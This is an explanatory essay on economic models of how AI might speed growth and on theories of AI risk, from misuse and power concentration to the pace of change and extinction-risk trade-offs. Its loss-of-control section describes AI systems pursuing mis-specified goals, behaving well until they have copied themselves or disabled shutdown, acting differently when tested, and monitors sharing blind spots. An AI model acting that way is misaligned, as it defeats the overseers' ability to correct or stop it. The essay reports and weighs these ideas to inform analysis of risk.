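The maximum speed-up rises sharply once AI takes over work that people do now. If AI takes over a quarter of human tasks and is infinitely good at them, progress can be up to 4 times as fast. At 90% of human tasks, the maximum is 225 times. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of human tasks, however good it is at them. If it takes over 60%, machines also have to become roughly 100 times as productive to reach that tenfold speed-up, but at 80% about 10 times is enough. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them. He expects potentially enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design,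 where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

Jones bases his choice of θ = −1 on an earlier study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They estimated a negative θ in every field, with a median of about −1. But they measured how results varied with the people on a team, and machines might combine with people differently. Jones also appeals to experience, noting that his computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

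### How the forecast depends on substitution

Economists usually describe bottlenecks using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A baker with unlimited flour and six eggs can't make many more cakes, so the elasticity between flour and eggs is close to zero. A delivery company can easily replace petrol vans with electric ones, so the elasticity between them is high. More exactly, the elasticity is the percentage by which people shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Economists call inputs complements if the elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

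In Jones's model the elasticity equals 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 means an elasticity of one half. Other values in the same formula, with machines still taking a third of the budget, give very different limits:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up from infinitely good machines |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.33 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.67 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 58 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Two people who agree about how good AI will become can therefore disagree by a factor of 25 about its effect, if one puts the elasticity of substitution between thinking and laboratory work at 0.5 and the other puts it at 0.9. Optimists can also argue that this elasticity will rise, because every new method that replaces an experiment with a calculation makes the substitution easier.

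All these figures are also for the initial jump in speed, and later gains will be smaller if ideas get harder to find. Jones points out that a much smaller acceleration would still matter enormously. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply a similar idea to the whole economy in their Brookings working paper, *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*. They argue that people change the world by physical means, such as an arm or an excavator, and that intelligence reduces waste in how people use those means. Once the waste is gone, more intelligence adds nothing, a limit they call intelligence saturation.

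Their equation combines a physical sector and an intelligence sector:

Y = (τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, P is what the physical sector supplies, I is what the intelligence sector supplies, and τ is the weight of the physical sector. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). The physical sector includes any work that someone has to do in person, such as surgery, classroom teaching and arguing in court.

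Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution between the intelligence and physical sectors at 0.6, which makes the two sectors complements. If intelligence grows forever while the physical sector stays fixed, output approaches a ceiling. For example, if the two sectors start out equal in size and weight, unlimited intelligence raises output at most 2.8-fold. With an elasticity above one, output would have no ceiling.

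They have no direct measurement of this elasticity, so they borrow the figure from research on how easily American manufacturers replace labour with capital. They also cite the record of earlier information technology. Computing power roughly halved in price every two years, but computers and related technology added no more than one percentage point to annual economic growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. This fits their theory, but those computers could do far fewer tasks than a general-purpose AI, so the comparison may understate what AI can add.

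The optimists' best reply is that AI could help people invent better physical equipment. A new catalyst lets the same factory produce more, which raises P. Kording and Marinescu hold the productivity of both sectors fixed in their simulations, so their ceiling applies to an economy that uses AI to run existing equipment better. The ceiling is much less informative about an economy that uses AI to design new equipment, where supporters of the maximalist case expect most of the gains.

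Robots could also expand the physical sector. Noah Smith expects better batteries to help put intelligence into many more machines. So far, though, robots have improved much more slowly than AI. According to Kording and Marinescu, the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving roughly every 13 years. The price of AI for a given task has been halving about every six months.

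### Weak links across the economy

In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". He notes that a desktop computer today gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and what hypothesis to test.

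Jones thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed up economic growth, which has been about 2% a year in the United States for 150 years. But most weak links have to disappear before growth accelerates much, so the large gains arrive late. Software, for example, makes up about 2% of the American economy, and he calculates that an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. He adds that weak links could also bring the dangers sooner, since someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one.

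Benjamin Jones describes a related "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back research within each field and slow fields then hold back the economy. A tenfold speed-up in materials science would not produce tenfold economic growth if health care and construction barely improved.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use economic history to estimate how strong these effects are. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. The gap was at least 5 points in the February version, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reprints in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Jones and Tonetti mark their figures as preliminary. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's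 summary of a talk by both economists, attributes about half of past economic growth to automation.

Their forecasts depend heavily on how soon AI and robots take over more tasks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites a result from their paper in which AI makes output only 4% higher by 2040, and an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", the economy is growing by 13% a year by 2040, which would double it in less than six years. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will happen earlier than Jones allows. A person can therefore accept that weak links exist and still expect very fast growth, if they think machines will soon replace the people who do the slow tasks.

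Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, reached a much smaller estimate with a simpler method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks. He put the share at just under 5% and the saving at roughly 15%, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. He lowered this to about 0.55% because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are relatively easy to learn.

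The multiplication is simple, but both inputs came from early evidence about what AI could do and what businesses could profitably automate. If AI instead affected 40% of tasks and saved 30% on each, the same method would give a gain of 12%. Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI would speed up science enough to affect the economy within the decade. His figure is an estimate of what AI saves on existing work, so it can't refute a forecast that depends on new discoveries.

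### How quickly people put AI to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to expect slow progress in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, roughly as electricity and the internet did, because people and institutions take time to change. In a later debate on the Limitless Podcast, Narayanan described four steps in this process. Developers create a new capability, companies turn it into products, and users learn how to fit those products into their work. Finally, business models, laws and social norms adapt, which takes the longest.

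A faster model shortens only the earliest of these steps. Narayanan recalled that people once expected the internet to make all kinds of knowledge work ten times more productive by sparing people trips to the library, but looking up facts was only part of the work. Similarly, a surgeon who operates twice as fast does not double the number of patients a hospital can treat.

He also doubts that AI can far outperform people at writing, which he considers more typical of real work than chess. Writing depends on knowledge of the world, some of which people can get only through experiments and experience, and there may be a limit to how persuasive any text can be.

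Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, took the other side, though he accepted that bottlenecks and delays matter. Both men expected the economy of 2027 to look much like that of 2025, so an uneventful 2027 would not show which of them is right. They disagree about what happens once AI surpasses the best people at every important cognitive task. Kokotajlo thinks fully automating the economy would then take something like one year rather than twenty.

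He bases this on how quickly the United States converted car factories to build aircraft in the Second World War. He guesses that superintelligent systems could carry out such a conversion three to five times faster than people did. The best people in a field often work several times faster than typical professionals, and he sees no reason why the limit on speed should lie just above the best person so far. He also expects rivalry between the United States and China to push both governments to cut regulations.

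Narayanan replied that countries would choose this wartime approach only if each assumed the other would. He worries that forecasts like Kokotajlo's could help bring about the race they describe. Much of their disagreement is therefore about politics. Faster approvals could shorten some delays, and new restrictions could lengthen them, regardless of how capable AI is.

Smith gives a more peaceful reason to expect faster adoption. If AI can find the small production tricks that companies like Zeiss rely on, lagging companies could catch up with the leaders much sooner. This could happen, for instance, in refining rare earths, where Chinese companies have a four-decade lead. He acknowledges that daily life and employment have changed little so far, even though AI has begun to solve famous mathematical problems.

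### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Recursive self-improvement could overcome many of these obstacles if it quickly produced AI that could do nearly every task. But AI research has bottlenecks of its own. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examine whether it could keep accelerating without people supplying ever more researchers and computing power. In the model they test against data, this happens if three quantities multiply to more than one:

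(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

If the product is below one, the process fizzles out, as it did with Xerox's photocopiers. If it equals one, AI keeps improving at a constant percentage rate.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about one, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms were both roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Gaining one point requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient, so for the process to sustain itself, a model that scores one point higher has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

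Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point of model improvement currently raises engineers' productivity by no more than about 9%. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. After models had gained 16 points, Anthropic's engineers reported that its model Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be about 4% per point. They conclude that AI research is not currently in a self-sustaining acceleration, although the effect appears to be getting stronger.

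The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate in which algorithms become ten times more efficient each year instead of three. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, which is below their figure of 9%. In *Economics of Recursive Self Improvement* (2026), a note from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of these researchers describe the calculation as very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

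Several bottlenecks could still end a burst of AI progress. Testing new algorithms requires a lot of computing power, so a company with unlimited AI researchers might run out of chips for their experiments. The easiest improvements may also go first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress could then speed up only until the remaining slow parts limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law.

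To allow for the shortage of chips, Kokotajlo and his co-authors asked AI researchers how much their work would slow down with less computing power. They then treated AI researchers working 30 times faster than people as a company that moves 30 times faster but has a thirtieth of the computing power for each unit of work. From this and other rough methods, they estimated that AI slightly better than the best human researchers would speed up AI research about 25-fold. The estimate relies on researchers' guesses about conditions they have never worked under.

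Revenue from better AI can also pay for more chips, which would ease the shortage. But this takes longer than improving software, and it depends on public support. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not spread to every field. Algorithms are relatively easy to test automatically, so AI could become extremely good at improving them while making slower progress at work where success is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could bring breakthroughs in mathematics, software and computational chemistry while messier fields moved slowly. They also say it might broaden if an AI system, in trying to improve its test scores, discovered a way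 to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data is scarce.

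## Theories of how the same capability raises risk

Critics can accept the gains that maximalists expect from AI and still object that intelligence has always served harmful ends as well as good ones. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs makes this objection in marginal notes on Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen credits human intelligence with science, medicine and wealth, and Jacobs writes beside this passage that Andreessen is pretending nobody ever used science and mathematics to make instruments of destruction. When Andreessen promises that AI will augment intelligence, Jacobs adds sarcastically that it won't augment any of the bad things people have done with their intelligence.

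According to the symmetry argument, intelligence helps people achieve their aims, including harmful ones, so anything that adds to intelligence also adds to their ability to do harm.

The two men disagree most clearly about war. Andreessen expects AI to reduce deaths in war because he thinks commanders make terrible decisions under pressure with poor information. Jacobs answers that countries at war often want to kill a lot of people. Better advice reduces the harm if most of it comes from mistakes, but increases it if most of it is intentional. Outside war, AI should likewise help prevent plane crashes, which hardly anyone wants, but it also helps fraudsters get what they want.

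By itself, the symmetry argument supports only the misuse claim, that expected harm rises by some amount. Intelligence has so far done much more good than harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), calls the overall effect of past inventions overwhelmingly positive. World population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. Risk would grow as fast as benefit, or faster, only if something changed this pattern. Writers on AI risk describe four ways this could happen: more people could become able to do great harm, people could lose control of AI, a few people could gain power over everyone else, and dangers could arrive faster than institutions respond.

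### Misuse: more people become able to do great harm

A mass attack requires someone who both wants to carry it out and is able to. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that few people meet both conditions today. Those with the skill to cause mass destruction usually have years of training, a promising career and a lot to lose. There are exceptions, such as the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who sent bombs by post and evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei worries that AI will give an expert's ability to people who want to kill but lack the skill or discipline to do it on a large scale.

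Suppose one person in ten million wants to cause mass harm, regardless of skill. If 10,000 people have the necessary ability, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.001, so there is about a one in a thousand chance that any exist. If AI gives that ability to 100 million people, the expected number is 10, and the chance that there are none is only about one in 22,000.

Nobody has measured the true proportion, but the result doesn't depend much on it. If half of the would-be attackers lost interest, the expected number would be 5, and the chance of at least one would still be more than 99%.

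The number of people who can use the same ability for good also rises ten-thousandfold, so by headcount alone, benefit and harm would grow equally. But a thousand people who independently discover the same vaccine give the world only one vaccine, whereas the harm from ten separate attacks accumulates.

Bostrom explores the extreme case in his "easy nukes" thought experiment. He asks what would have happened if people could have made an atomic bomb from common materials instead of scarce uranium or plutonium. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, because others would have discovered it too. Most people would never have used such a bomb, but a few would have, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them too the "apocalyptic residual".

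Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn and being unable to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a crime, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have widely varying motives. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

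A weapon that does more damage per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced something that could kill billions in a single use, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

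The economist Robin Hanson replies in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more harm with guns, poison, germs or hacking. This is good evidence against a steady trend but weaker evidence against a sudden jump, since nuclear weapons had still killed no one in July 1945, the month before Hiroshima.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict Amodei's claim that ability and motive rarely go together. He answers that when an attack requires a lot of skill, the attackers who succeed will be skilled, even if most people who want to attack are not. He takes more seriously the objection that people who could use AI to carry out an attack may never try. Most violent loners may lack the patience for a project that takes months, and a disease could infect the attacker too. But he considers this flimsy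 protection, because motives change and ideological groups such as the 9/11 hijackers will put in the time.

### Whether defenders gain as much

The offence-defence balance describes whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. People often express it as a fixed ratio, such as an attacker having to spend three times as much as the defender to win. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio can change as both sides invest more. They write the expected success of an attack as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D the defender's, and examine how it changes when A and D grow together. This matters for AI because both sides can use it, and it could multiply what each can do.

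In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, growth in investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. While investment is low, attackers can exploit gaps in the defence, but once it is high enough, the defender covers nearly everything. France's Maginot Line of fortifications did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and German forces took advantage of this gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

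An article in War on the Rocks applies the same idea to software flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws the defender missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Expected flaws the attacker can use | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
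| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

Better tools eventually help the defender, but only when they find almost every flaw. When each side finds 99% of the flaws, an attacker who needs just one way in still has a 63% chance of succeeding. In practice, defenders benefit from being able to examine their own code before they release it, but users often delay installing updates, which helps attackers.

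The defender's eventual advantage also depends on being able to cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders can do this against missiles, but think they may be able to against drone swarms. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite them to support the opposite worry, that drones may favour attackers because a swarm currently costs much less to build than to stop. Both claims could be true if defenders gain the advantage only after both sides have many more drones.

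Amodei expects defenders to have the most trouble in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while defenders have to detect it and organise vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. He is more hopeful about cybersecurity, where he thinks defence could keep up if people invest in it properly. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that technology can protect against biological attacks as well as enable them, and suggest installing germ-killing ultraviolet light indoors, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to detect new diseases.

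Some people find history reassuring. According to *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that attack and defence have both improved enormously in computing and biology over the last century without much change in the balance between them, and that AI may follow the same pattern. In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe finds one part of the evidence, a graph of deaths in conflict, less reassuring. Such deaths don't measure the balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. For example, nuclear weapons made it far easier to destroy a city, but fear of retaliation may have prevented wars.

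Better defences can make war more likely. If a nuclear power developed an effective missile shield, it could strike first without fearing retaliation. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that its rivals might therefore feel pressure to attack before the shield was ready. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* concludes that peace depends more on statecraft than on inventing defensive technology, though it allows that AI and biotechnology may be partial exceptions.

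Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that societies should aim for resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it. They doubt that AI companies can prevent misuse by controlling the model alone. A model that writes a persuasive email often lacks the context to determine whether the user intends marketing or fraud, so they would rely more on email filters and other defences outside the model. This approach suits frequent, fairly small harms because defenders can learn from each one. It would protect much less against an attack that kills millions the first time it happens, unless people had prepared defences in advance.

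### Whether bottlenecks slow attackers equally

Physical bottlenecks slow attackers as well as researchers. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. It failed even though a senior member had trained in virology. Amodei believes such a project would be substantially easier now. But an attacker with perfect advice from an AI still has to obtain materials and do physical work without being caught.

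Even so, the bottlenecks may slow attacks less than they slow cures. Attackers don't need to get approval or avoid side effects, so they can skip much of the testing a new medicine goes through. They may also accept a plan that will probably fail, and, as Charles Jones points out, they may need to break only one weak link.

But secrecy slows attackers down. They can't openly recruit experts, ask colleagues for help or practise as often as they like, so trial and error may be harder for them than for a legitimate laboratory.

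AI's effect on an attacker's chances also depends on how many difficult steps it helps with. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with a 20% chance of success. The plan succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts. If AI doubles the chance of success at every step, the plan succeeds about once in 100 attempts, which is 32 times as often. If AI can't help with one of the steps, the plan succeeds only 16 times as often. And if the authorities make one step practically impossible, the plan will almost certainly fail even with the best AI.

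A legitimate project whose five steps each succeed 80% of the time already succeeds about one time in three, so AI can at most triple its chances. An attack with much longer odds has room for a larger increase. This is one way the same improvement could raise harm by a larger factor than benefit, although harm starts from a much lower level. Research with odds as long as the attack's would gain just as much.

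The calculation also shows why guarding a single essential step helps. Amodei supports legally requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders. The United States had no such federal requirement when he wrote.

### Loss of control: errors cost more as AI does more

A chatbot that misunderstands what its user wants gives a bad answer, but an AI agent that runs a company's accounts can send the company's money to the wrong place because of the same mistake.

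As AI systems become more reliable, risk falls only if reliability improves faster than the stakes rise. Suppose a system makes a serious error once in 1,000 tasks, and each error costs $1,000. The average loss is $1 per task. A better system errs only once in 10,000 tasks, so its owners trust it with more important work, where each error costs $1 million. The average loss is now $100 per task, a hundred times higher, even though the system is ten times as reliable.

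The most serious errors would be in the AI's goals. In a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky illustrates how people could overlook such an error with a story, possibly apocryphal, about researchers who trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passed the researchers' tests but failed the army's. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

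Yudkowsky also imagines people training an AI to value human happiness by showing it smiling faces. While the AI is weak, pleasing people is the easiest way to get smiles, so it behaves as its makers hope. If it became much more powerful, it could satisfy the same aim without making anyone happy, by filling the world with tiny molecular smiley faces.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons people might not be able to correct such a system. Developers currently rely on human evaluators to notice and penalise bad behaviour, but this stops working once the evaluators can no longer understand what the AI is doing. Developers can also withdraw a faulty model, but a capable enough AI could behave well until it had copied itself or disabled the systems for shutting it down.

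Some people go further and argue that powerful AI will inevitably seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. On this view, an AI trained on many difficult tasks would learn to seek power in general. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. In his company's research, models pick up many humanlike motives from human writing and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. He makes the more moderate claim that AI systems develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these behaviours could be persistent and destructive. He considers this a real risk but doesn't think theory shows that it is inevitable, or even probable.

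Andreessen rejects the whole idea, saying that AI is not alive and therefore has no goals. But Yudkowsky's example requires only a system that chooses actions according to how many smiles they will produce, and such a system doesn't have to be alive.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they expect companies to let AI make important decisions only after it has performed reliably in less important ones, and to keep limiting and monitoring what it can do. This should catch many ordinary errors, but it works less well for an error like the one in Yudkowsky's example, which doesn't show until the AI becomes powerful. Amodei adds that a model may behave better when it can tell that people are testing it.

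Another hope is that many competing AIs will check one another, as people do, but this works best if they make different mistakes. Suppose ten AIs monitor a system, and each has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous action. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten if they all share the same blind spot. Amodei fears that their mistakes would be closer to shared than independent, because companies use similar training methods and many systems may derive from a few underlying models. He also says that good AIs may not be able to stop a few bad ones in areas where attack is much easier than defence.

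### Concentration of power: fewer people have to consent

A ruler who wants to crush opponents needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and they can refuse. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could remove this check. If drones and robots replaced soldiers and police, and software replaced officials, whoever controlled them would need hardly anyone's consent. The regime could also long outlast its founder by continuing to copy AI systems it had found to be loyal.

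Amodei also expects surveillance to become more powerful. A government could record conversations in public places and use AI to work out who disagrees with it, a task that previously required too many people. He thinks authoritarian states are the greatest danger, but he also worries that in democracies, the safeguards against turning the armed forces on the public could fail if only a few people need to take part. He thinks people should also watch AI companies, including his own.

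People also have influence because the economy needs their work. Amodei fears that if AI did most of that work, ordinary people would lose this leverage and a few very rich people could control government policy. The benefit and the risk are hard to separate here because the more useful AI is, the more power its owners get by deciding who can use it.

Faster growth could also widen the gap between countries. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the American economy had grown half as fast from 1950 to 2020, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. The effect is stronger when growth accelerates. In their hypothetical example, two countries follow the same accelerating path, but one starts slightly ahead. Its economy is about 20 times as large as the other's at one point and about 150 times as large later.

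One possible protection is for several countries or companies to have comparably powerful AI. Amodei worries that the leader could use its AI to build better AI and pull further ahead. That depends on how strong recursive self-improvement is, and Cunningham and colleagues found that AI research was not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way. Even a balance of power between governments would not protect citizens from their own government, which could have enough AI to repress them without having enough to conquer its rivals.

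Measures against misuse can concentrate power further. Restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would keep it from most would-be attackers, but would give those organisations more power. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such restrictions partly because relying on a few companies leaves society with single points of failure. Bostrom's main remedies for a vulnerable world are extremely effective policing and global governance, but the surveillance needed to stop every would-be mass murderer could also be used to suppress any opposition movement.

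### Pace: dangers arrive faster than institutions respond

AI could also cause trouble by speeding up progress, even if nobody misused it and it never escaped control. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by compressing the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Second World War, including the atomic bombings, would last about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

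If AI made technological progress ten times faster, people's thinking and the work of parliaments and courts wouldn't speed up to match. If everything did speed up equally, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Suppose a serious new danger appears every ten years, and governments take ten years to control each one. On average, they face one uncontrolled danger at a time. If dangers appear ten times as often and governments respond no faster, they face ten at once. If AI helps governments respond twice as fast, they still face five.

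This makes each year more dangerous, but it doesn't necessarily make a century's worth of progress more dangerous overall, because there are still ten dangers and each still lasts ten years. The total risk rises if governments can't handle several dangers at once or have no time to learn from one before the next arrives. It could fall for dangers that end when someone invents a protective technology, because faster research would also bring the protection sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the annual risk of global catastrophe to be higher for many years, but they do not claim that rapid progress is worse than slow progress.

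Bostrom's urn follows a similar pattern. If each major invention has a one in a thousand chance of being a black ball, the total risk is about 10% over a hundred inventions and about 63% over a thousand. Making a thousand inventions in a decade instead of a century brings the danger forward without changing the total risk, unless haste makes people less careful.

Haste may well increase the risk, especially when countries or companies compete. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. But before an American bomb test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculation about the atmosphere had given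 a 1% chance of disaster, and ten more years of study could have settled the question. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

Amodei hopes people can use trustworthy AI to foresee and prevent many of these problems, but some dangers may appear before such AI exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the speed of human thought and the schedules of institutions to keep limiting good decisions, even with superintelligent advisers. Governments could save time by letting AI make some decisions itself, but this would increase the harm from any error in its aims.

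## Models that weigh the gains against the risk of catastrophe

Several economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's potential benefits. They treat the gains and the danger as possible outcomes of one gamble. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) argues that AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the same kind of world where it raises living standards enormously.

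### A single gamble

In the simplest version, people choose once. If they use the AI, it kills everyone with probability d, and otherwise it makes everyone richer. Utility is a number for how good a year of someone's life is, with death counting as zero. People should accept the gamble if

(1 − d) × utility with AI > utility without AI

Filling in the numbers requires an estimate of how much people value being alive compared with being richer. In the United States, a life is typically valued at $10 million. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so Jones takes a year of life to be worth about six times a year's consumption.

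Many formulas fit that figure. If today's consumption is 1 and consumption with AI is c, utility could be logarithmic, 6 + ln c, or it could be 7 − 1/c. Both formulas give 6 today and rise at the same rate at first. As people get richer, the first keeps rising without limit, while the second never reaches 7.

| Consumption with AI | Utility if 6 + ln c | Highest acceptable risk | Utility if 7 − 1/c | Highest acceptable risk |
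|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 6.69 | 10.4% | 6.50 | 7.7% |
| 10 times | 8.30 | 27.7% | 6.90 | 13.0% |
| 100 times | 10.61 | 43.4% | 6.99 | 14.2% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Anything short of certainty | 7 | 14.3% |

With logarithmic utility, every tenfold rise in consumption adds 2.3 to utility, however rich people already are. With a utility of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption, the first tenfold rise adds 0.9 and the next adds only 0.09, because people soon have nearly everything that money can usefully buy. They start with a utility of 6 and can gain at most 1 more, but would lose all 6 in a catastrophe. They therefore need at least a six in seven chance of survival, which limits the acceptable risk to one in seven, or 14.3%. People who tire quickly of extra consumption are cautious because they have much less to gain than to lose.

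Economists use γ (gamma) to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a γ of 1, and the utility function 7 − 1/c has a γ of 2. Jones finds it unappealing that someone with logarithmic utility would accept almost certain extinction for a chance at unlimited wealth, and he notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

### Jones on growth and longer lives

Jones starts with an AI that people can switch off. While it runs, consumption grows by 10% a year, and each year brings a 1% chance of extinction. He says he made up the risk figure. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption, since 10% growth is ten times the 1% risk. A year of life is worth six years of consumption today, but it becomes worth more as people get richer, so at some point they should switch the AI off.

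With logarithmic utility they stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a one in three risk of extinction. With a γ of 2 they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never switch the AI on in either case. The threshold is about 1.7% a year, and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to know whether AI is above or below it.

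His fuller model has a one-off risk at the moment people adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births. With a γ of 2, the value of the whole future is proportional to

7/r − 1/(r + g)

where g is the growth rate and r is the discount rate plus the death rate, here 2%. Without AI this comes to 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, it comes to about 342. That is only 5% more, so people should refuse any risk above 4.9%. Even if AI made consumption unlimited overnight, the total would be 350 and the highest acceptable risk 7.1%. This is half the 14.3% in the single gamble, because people in this model would have become much richer without AI anyway.

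Longer lives change the result far more. If AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years, then r falls to 1.5%, the total rises to about 458, and the highest acceptable risk rises to 29%.

| Speed at which consumption loses its value | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
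| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk. An extra dollar means little to a rich person, but an extra year of life means at least as much as ever. By the same formula, if AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, people with a γ of 2 should still accept a risk of up to about 26% for the medical gains alone.

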